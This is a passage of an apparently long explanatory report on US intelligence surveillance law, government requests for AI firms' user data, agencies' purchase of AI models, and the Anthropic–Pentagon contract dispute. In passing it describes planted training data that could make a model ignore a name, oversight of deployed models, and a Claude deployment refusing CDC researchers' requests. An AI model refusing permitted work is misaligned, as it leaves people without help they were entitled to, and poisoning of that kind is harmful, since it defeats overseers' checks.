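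That dispute led the law to lapse in 2026. In April, about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in the House to block longer renewals, and Congress extended the law by only ten days, according to Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Congress then added 45 days, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The House had also passed a renewal until 2029, to which Republicans had attached a ban on a government digital currency, but in June the Senate voted 52–47 against taking up the bill. Section 702 expired on 12 June after the House failed to pass another short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports.

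Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, and the law lets the agencies continue until that approval expires. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might begin to refuse orders. Supporters hoped to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not decided as of 18 November.

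### Does Section 702 cover AI companies?

The law probably covers companies that run AI assistants. It applies to companies that provide the public with communications, computer storage or processing, and assistant companies store and process what people send them. In 2024 Congress extended it to other businesses with access to the equipment that carries or stores communications. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center told Congress that the change covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The law has no exemption for AI, but no court has ruled in a published decision on whether a person's conversation with a machine counts as a communication.

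Google and Microsoft, which already receive Section 702 demands, do not publish how many government requests concern Gemini or Copilot. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish are more useful because most of their business is AI. The table combines the counts in OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the same report for 2024, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The counts cover requests from police and other government bodies but exclude national security demands.

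| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose elevenfold in eighteen months, while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled. Investigators have evidently learned that assistants hold useful evidence. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content in late 2025, affecting 84 accounts. Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 20 for account details and 2 for content, and supplied data in 9 cases, according to its *Government Requests Report*.

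US law allows companies to publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025, covering national security letters and surveillance orders, and Anthropic reported 0–99 for 2024. Both ranges include zero, so outsiders can't tell whether an agency has ever used Section 702 on either company.

The national security demands OpenAI received affected at most 249 accounts in half a year, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. This is strong evidence that agencies weren't using legal orders to collect ChatGPT conversations in bulk during those months, but it doesn't rule out secret interception of the kind Google suffered.

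### The dispute over safeguards

The agencies argue that Section 702 is indispensable and under control. The government told NPR that more than 60 per cent of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing drew on it. The agencies' *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* shows that the FBI's searches for information about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and explains that the bureau refers possible deliberate misuse to its inspectors. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches complied with the rules.

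Critics respond that the count is incomplete. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, according to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The court approved another year of collection anyway. The ruling was still secret in October, after the government's own deadline for reviewing it for release had passed. Searches that nobody logged are missing from both the annual total and the audits, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out, so the FBI's compliance rate covers only the searches it recorded.

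The recorded fall is so large that the FBI probably does search for Americans far less than it used to. But the figure rose by a third between 2024 and 2025, which ODNI described as a slight increase.

The two sides also disagree about the Constitution. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it has already lawfully collected, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax return in a tax fraud case. The surveillance court has agreed that such a search is not a separate constitutional event. But taxpayers send their returns to the government themselves, whereas the government can collect an American's messages under Section 702 only because the person at the other end is a foreigner. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York found that the FBI should have obtained a warrant for such searches in a terrorism case.

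More than two dozen civil liberties groups argued in November 2026 that AI makes a warrant requirement more urgent because it lowers the cost of analysing Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. The requirement would protect only Americans, so it would not help a ChatGPT user in Berlin or Taipei.

### DeepSeek, seen from abroad

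Foreign governments worry about DeepSeek's app much as other countries worry about American assistants. DeepSeek stated in its 2025 privacy policy that it stored prompts, files and the rhythm of users' typing on servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. In January 2025, security researchers also found that anyone could open a DeepSeek database containing users' conversations.

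Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data that month. Taiwan, Australia and several US states and agencies soon banned the app from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its policy.

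South Korea's finding concerned a transfer between companies, and there is much less public evidence of a transfer to the Chinese state. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had shared user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but the official gave no proof and Reuters could not confirm the claim. China publishes no counts of government demands for user data, not even vague ranges like those OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

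The restrictions mostly apply to the app, because DeepSeek does not receive the prompts when someone else runs the model. Microsoft bars its employees from using the app but sells access to R1 from its own data centres.

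## How do intelligence agencies get AI from private companies?

Intelligence agencies get their most capable AI by buying it. The CIA's venture fund invests in start-ups, the agencies rent computing from cloud companies, and since 2024 they have also bought access to frontier models on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. These channels build on one another. For example, in November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude on a secret network. Claude ran in Amazon's cloud, and agencies reached it through software from Palantir, in which the CIA's fund had invested early.

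### In-Q-Tel

In the late 1990s the CIA wanted technology from Silicon Valley, but small start-ups were not interested in government contracts, as Smith explained in *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* (2014). The CIA used a venture fund, In-Q-Tel, to reach them. Taxpayers give the fund about $100 million a year, according to German's *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (2025). In-Q-Tel agrees a programme of work with the government each year and keeps any profits for its own use.

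In-Q-Tel's staff look into about 1,000 companies a year. Specialists question a promising company about its technology, sometimes for months, and In-Q-Tel then usually invests alongside commercial funds. Slides from In-Q-Tel (2024) list $250,000 to $500,000 for a simple purchase of shares, and up to $3 million for a deal in which the company also adapts its product for an agency.

In-Q-Tel also introduces the company to people in the agencies, who try the product and suggest changes. At one demonstration, a communications balloon from the company Altaeros tore apart in the air. The agency that wanted it, which German does not name, suggested buying stronger fabric from a military supplier, and this worked.

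In-Q-Tel judges itself by how many products agencies test and adopt. By 2014, agencies had tested products from more than 70 per cent of the 225 companies it had backed, according to Smith, a former CIA general counsel. He gave no figure for how many they kept using, which would be a better measure of the fund's value. In-Q-Tel has said that commercial investors put in about $40 for every dollar of its own. They would probably have invested some of that money anyway, because In-Q-Tel looks for companies that can also sell to ordinary customers.

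### What the CIA got from Palantir

Peter Thiel and his co-founders started Palantir because they believed the methods PayPal had used against credit card fraud could also find terrorists. The software combines scattered records so that an analyst can see, for example, that a phone number in one file belongs to a traveller in another. According to Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley*, the company still had no customers in 2005.

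In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million in Palantir. Thiel and his fund covered most of the initial $30 million cost, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Wikipedia summarises. Palantir gave its early investors, including In-Q-Tel, no seats on its board.

Working with the CIA was probably worth more to Palantir than the money. *Forbes* reported in 2013 that the agency had been Palantir's only customer until 2008, and the company's engineers revised the software as CIA analysts tried it. Truthdig, which criticizes the arrangement, claims that the CIA also gave Palantir access to secret databases. Engineers may well need to see some of an agency's data to fit software to it, but that would not entitle Palantir to take the data away or use it for other customers.

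In-Q-Tel describes itself as a non-controlling investor. It may ask for information about a company or for a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. The CIA therefore learns early what a company is building and can influence the product while the company is small and needs customers. The stake does not give the CIA control of the company or a right to its other customers' data, and the company can still sell to customers outside intelligence. Palantir's business with corporations, for example, was taking off by 2016, according to Fortune (2025).

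Critics object that In-Q-Tel avoids the usual rules for government purchases and that a few of its board members have had ties to companies it backed. It also keeps some of its investments and their total value secret. According to German, an estimate based on tax records puts the total at no less than $1.8 billion since 1999. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every five weeks in the first half of 2026. In-Q-Tel's largest deals were worth $3 million in 2013, according to Fortune (2013). An investment of that size can still matter to a start-up, but it buys no influence over a frontier developer.

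### Classified clouds

Agencies could not use large language models on secret material until they could run them inside classified networks, because the public version of ChatGPT sends prompts to OpenAI's servers. Running a model takes a lot of hardware. One with 400 billion adjustable numbers, stored in two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Just loading it would fill ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and thousands of analysts using it at once would need many more.

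The CIA had begun to solve this problem in 2013, when it hired Amazon to build and run a cloud on government premises for all the intelligence agencies. It wanted cheaper and more flexible computing for ordinary software. IBM, which had offered a lower price, challenged the award, but a federal judge ruled for Amazon, and the cloud opened in 2014. Agencies could now rent computing when they needed it instead of buying enough servers for their busiest day. Amazon could cite the CIA's trust when selling to banks and other cautious buyers.

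A single supplier has little reason to cut its prices. For the next contract, the CIA chose five companies to compete for each piece of work.

| Year | Buyer | Suppliers | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | CIA, for all US intelligence agencies | Amazon | $600 million over ten years |
| 2020 | CIA, for all US intelligence agencies | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Tens of billions of dollars over 15 years |
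| 2022 | NSA | Amazon | Up to $10 billion |
| 2022 | Defense Department | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Up to $9 billion |

The figures for the intelligence agencies come from press reports, and the later ones are spending limits or forecasts rather than money spent. Large contracts can lead to legal challenges. The NSA chose Amazon in 2021, but after Microsoft protested, the agency had to evaluate the bids again before it confirmed its choice.

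These clouds gave AI developers a way in through their commercial partners. OpenAI's models reached classified networks through Microsoft, and Anthropic's through Amazon.

### Moving a model onto a classified network

A trained model is a set of files, so a company can copy it. Engineers typically check the files for malicious code and move them into the classified network on a storage device or through a link that lets data travel only inwards. Government officials test the system and authorise it for a particular level of secrecy. Other engineers then connect it to the agency's databases.

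Microsoft built an isolated service that gives intelligence agencies access to OpenAI's GPT-4. William Chappell, a Microsoft executive, told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the company had spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. The service was live by then, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it. The public had been using GPT-4 for almost 14 months. The Cipher Brief calls Anthropic the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks, which is right only if the earlier GPT-4 service is credited to Microsoft, as a cloud company, rather than OpenAI.

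An isolated model can't search the web, so the agency has to bring in news and other public sources. It also doesn't improve as soon as the public version does, because each update has to go through the same transfer and checks.

Microsoft set up its isolated GPT-4 to read files without learning from them. A model trained on a secret report might later repeat the report's contents to someone without permission to see them. Without changing the model, software can instead find relevant documents and add them to the prompt for a single answer. That software must check what each user may read, or an analyst working on Iran could ask an innocent question and receive the name of a spy in Moscow.

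On a classified network, the developer's ordinary staff can't see the agency's prompts. This protects the agency's secrets, but it deprives the developer of examples of mistakes and its usual means of spotting abuse. OpenAI says it found a partial solution for its Pentagon deployment. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud service with OpenAI's own safety software, including classifiers that the company can run and update, and OpenAI employees with security clearances who work with the system. This lets some of the developer's staff work inside the classified network without requiring the data to leave it.

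A model for intelligence work also needs different refusal rules. The public version may decline to discuss a document marked secret or explain how a missile works, both routine tasks for a weapons analyst. In June 2024 Anthropic changed its terms to let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. A year later it introduced Claude Gov, models that it said refused less often when given classified material and were better at languages important to national security. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government the same month and offered some agencies custom models. A company can relax a model's trained refusals for these customers while keeping its contract terms and separate filters.

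Agencies also build tools around commercial models. The CIA's Osiris used several in 2024, according to an official who would not tell the Associated Press which ones. In such cases, the agency's own work is mostly connecting a purchased model to its data, users and security rules.

### The Pentagon contracts of July 2025

The NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agencies that run spy satellites and analyse their images all belong to the Defense Department, so the department's AI contracts can matter to intelligence even when the military signs them. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The government may spend up to $200 million on each award, but has not promised to spend that much.

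The awards paid for prototypes rather than finished products. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in The Intercept in September 2026, made their terms clearer. The news site and a legal group had obtained more than 400 pages through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build tools for fighting, logistics and military intelligence, and all four contracts provided for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

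An amendment dated 27 February 2026 extended OpenAI's contract to cover classified networks. It allowed OpenAI's engineers to work at military commands and help staff install and use the system. Officials blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight", so outsiders can't compare it with OpenAI's public description of its safeguards. The documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but Biddle was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

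One of the documents defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February suggested that OpenAI had accepted that version of the contract. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said the document was not the final version.

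OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language but that the Pentagon had proposed it, which confirms that the military asked for a model that would seldom refuse. The Pentagon said the phrase appeared in no active contract with the company, but that denial does not cover earlier versions. Neither has given The Intercept the final text, so the public can't verify what they signed. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the contract papers came from the government.

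The Pentagon got engineers as well as software from the contracts. The money was small for the companies. If Anthropic had earned its full $200 million evenly over two years, the term of OpenAI's contract, it would have received $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The companies probably also valued the chance to learn what a large government customer needs and to compete for later work.

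In March 2026 OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's service under their existing agreement, and that serving them would require a new one. OpenAI's engineers could still support military intelligence staff elsewhere in the department.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified systems with eight companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon, was not among them. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Democratic senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had released virtually no details of the contracts.

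Even public contracts can be hard to find. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command that is visible in the government's database only to users who log in. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, used to lead both that command and the NSA, but this doesn't show that he arranged the contract.

### The June 2026 memorandum

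On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that the memorandum called on agencies like the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is less specific about the FBI. The phrase applies to the "national security enterprise", which includes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. That covers the FBI's intelligence work, but Trump names the bureau's director only as one of the memorandum's addressees and gives him no separate task.

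The director of national intelligence has many tasks, most of them shared with the defence secretary or the head of the NSA.

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Change purchasing procedures so that agencies can quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers | 3 October 2026 |
| Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models from theft and distillation | 3 October 2026 |
| Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | 3 October 2026 |
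| Submit standard methods for testing AI systems | 3 October 2026 |
| Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI | None given |
| End contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies | None given |

Through the partnerships, agencies could warn companies about foreign spies, could help them vet employees and could hold joint exercises in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. The agencies would get a closer look at the companies' systems and at attempts to steal them.

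Trump also ordered agencies to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing AI systems the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This may conflict with OpenAI's control over its safety software, because a new classifier that blocked more requests could count as a material change. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract terms. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year to the order to end contracts.

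Outside commentators disagree about whether the memorandum loosens or tightens limits on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it pays only lip service to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach after a period in which companies had a relatively free hand. The text offers some support for both views. Trump cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI. The new ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. But Trump also required testing and better protection of models. A classified annex, due by 3 September, may matter more than either interpretation.

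Five days after Trump signed the presidential order, Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) that agencies' technology chiefs still had no clear direction on how to obtain and use Anthropic's cyber model.

Congress may give the FBI a more definite role. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directs the FBI's counterintelligence division and a national counterintelligence centre to brief AI developers on foreign threats and collect information the developers volunteer. The bill would start a three-year NSA programme for sharing intelligence with frontier developers. It would also require the director of national intelligence to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before agencies deploy it. The House version would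 pay for wider access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Britain

Britain uses similar channels on a smaller scale. In 2018 its government set up the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, initially with £85 million, to back technology companies much as In-Q-Tel does. In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that GCHQ had arranged a high-security cloud from Amazon for its own use and that of MI5 and MI6, the domestic and foreign intelligence services. Industry experts estimated the deal's value at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years. The newspaper's sources said that the data would stay in Britain and that Amazon would have no access to it.

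British agencies have less power over their suppliers because most frontier developers are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to a US company. Keeping data in Britain protects it from some risks but doesn't guarantee that agencies can get the next model if the US government restricts exports.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, often before their release. The tests can show British officials what a model can do, but they don't give GCHQ a right to keep using it.

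### Buying or building

Agencies no longer train the strongest models themselves because the companies have more money, chips and specialists. At the early 2026 rate, a year of Anthropic's computing would cost almost a quarter of the US National Intelligence Program's budget. Some of that computing ran models for customers rather than training them, but an agency would also have to run models for its analysts. A company can spread the cost over millions of users, while an agency would pay all of it and its model might be outdated within months.

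Buying commercial AI has disadvantages. Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that developers design general-purpose AI for office productivity, while military systems must work despite missing data, deception and broken communications. This matters more for a drone under fire than for an analyst summarising foreign newspapers. But intelligence officers are also fed false information, and a model's success in business gives little assurance that it will detect it.

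An agency also loses some ability to inspect what it uses. It can test a model's answers, but it usually can't examine all the training data. If an enemy had planted examples in that data that made the model ignore a certain name, ordinary tests might miss the problem.

Cloud models also need a working connection to a data centre. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement allows only cloud use, so an officer who loses that connection can't switch to a copy stored on a laptop.

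A downloadable model avoids some of these problems, because an agency can adapt it to its own data and run it where it likes. Trump's memorandum allows agencies to customise models or build their own when commercial products are unsuitable. But several of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and Congress has banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements included two American alternatives: Nvidia, which sells chips and also publishes models, and Reflection, a start-up that set out in 2025 to build downloadable frontier models.

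Having several suppliers reduces an agency's dependence on any one of them, but less than the number of contracts suggests. An agency that switches to another company's model must repeat the transfer and security checks. Analysts must also retest every tool built on the old model, because the new one may misread a dialect or refuse a request that the old one handled well. Replacing a supplier may therefore take months, even when the agency can legally end the contract immediately.

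## Who sets the limits when a company and the state disagree?

A company can refuse to supply technology for a use it objects to, but a government can usually find another supplier. In three disputes since 2018, governments kept getting the kind of technology they wanted, and there is no public evidence that any of them made a company support a use it had rejected. The consequences of refusing have grown, though. Google gave up a small contract in 2018, while in 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

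### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon's drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. In April 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to build software that would pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the footage. Google joined as a contractor that year without announcing it, and many of its employees learned of the work from press reports in March 2018.

Google said its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. Many employees rejected that distinction because an analyst who finds a vehicle faster can also help strike it sooner. More than 3,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned.

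The protest worked because Google needed its AI specialists more than it needed the contract. Managers told staff that the work was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed hopes of as much as $250 million a year. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles, promising not to develop weapons or surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms".

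The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, according to press reports in 2019. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, later took charge of much of the project. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's main Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion, about 140 times the sum Google's managers had mentioned to staff.

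In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge, Google dropped both promises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, pointed to global competition and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google also had a commercial motive, since its rivals were already selling AI to the military. By May 2026 it was one of the eight companies with agreements for classified Pentagon systems. The employees had won a change in company policy, which later management could reverse without breaking any contract or law.

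### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence service, roughly equivalent to the NSA. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that it had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank in Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Leaked documents showed about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in Microsoft's Dutch data centres, equal to some 200 million hours of audio. Unnamed Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets.

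Microsoft employees had already been protesting against the company's contracts with the Israeli military. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its technology to harm people, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August reports, it hired a law firm to investigate again.

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, saying that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators relied on Microsoft's own business records and did not open the customer's files. Those records supported parts of the reporting, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. A cloud company can therefore enforce some limits without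 reading a customer's data, as long as it still runs the service.

Unit 8200 lost a supplier because of the decision but probably kept its recordings. The *Guardian* reported, citing intelligence sources, that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's instead. Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts, including those for cybersecurity, and dismissed several employees over the protests. Israel could do little to punish Microsoft in the company's largest markets, whereas Anthropic's dispute was with its own government.

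### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of that dispute, setting out facts that neither side contested. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding. The Pentagon raised no security objection to those terms at first and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

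In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a clause to that effect in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

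Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company was also concerned that surveillance law had fallen behind. Agencies can lawfully buy Americans' location records from data brokers, for example, but they have never had enough analysts to study everyone in them. A model that could do so would greatly expand lawful surveillance without a vote in Congress.

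Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. He also denied that the department wanted weapons that operate without human involvement. On that account, the dispute was mainly about who should decide how the AI could be used, since the two sides barely disagreed about the uses. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. Officials can also rewrite that policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a promise they could not withdraw on their own.

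The Pentagon had a serious argument against letting a company limit how the military uses its technology. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company, and officers need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

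Anthropic had little control, however. The California court found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change a model or shut it down after delivery. Anthropic would therefore have had to trust the military to observe its restrictions. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. The judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

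Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do", and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

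Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That message makes it hard to believe that he thought the company might sabotage American forces.

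Anthropic told the courts that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its revenue nevertheless more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Lin's temporary injunction in March probably helped by reassuring customers. A start-up that depended on defence work might have had to give in within weeks.

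### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. It accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused, allowing the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", subject to existing law and the department's safety rules. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

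OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns but had a better way of dealing with them, because it could check some uses with its own safety software and security-cleared staff instead of relying on a written promise. It also said the contract referred to the laws and policies in force at signing, so a looser policy adopted later would not weaken the contract's limits.

Critics said the original wording on surveillance mostly restated existing law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days the two sides added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment also bars the deliberate tracking of Americans through purchased personal data, a restriction close to what Anthropic had asked for.

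Because of the word "intentionally", the contract may not protect Americans whose messages an agency collects while watching a foreigner. The limit on weapons depends on Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted a ban that applied regardless of that policy. In an internal memo leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was hardly neutral, as a competitor who had just lost the business. But outsiders can't judge how well the safeguards work while the contract's section on oversight remains secret.

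### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The courts disagreed about his motive and reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
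| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why Hegseth acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against that designation | The other designation stands |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair hearing. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice.

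Two of the three appeals court judges read the 2018 law as requiring no hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even if the company never touched the model again. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded them: Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's assertion that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law also required malice.

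Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The complaint about an operation traced back to a remark an unnamed executive made to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. But courts usually defer to the government on security, and the appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's worry was reasonable.

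The court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Anthropic differed from its rivals in refusing to sign, since every developer trains its models and any model may refuse a request. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. If the ruling survives, a company that negotiates over limits will risk losing its other defence customers as well as the contract under negotiation.

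On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

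In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, although that is a weak basis for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but according to Mondaq, contractors need to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

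### The NSA and Mythos

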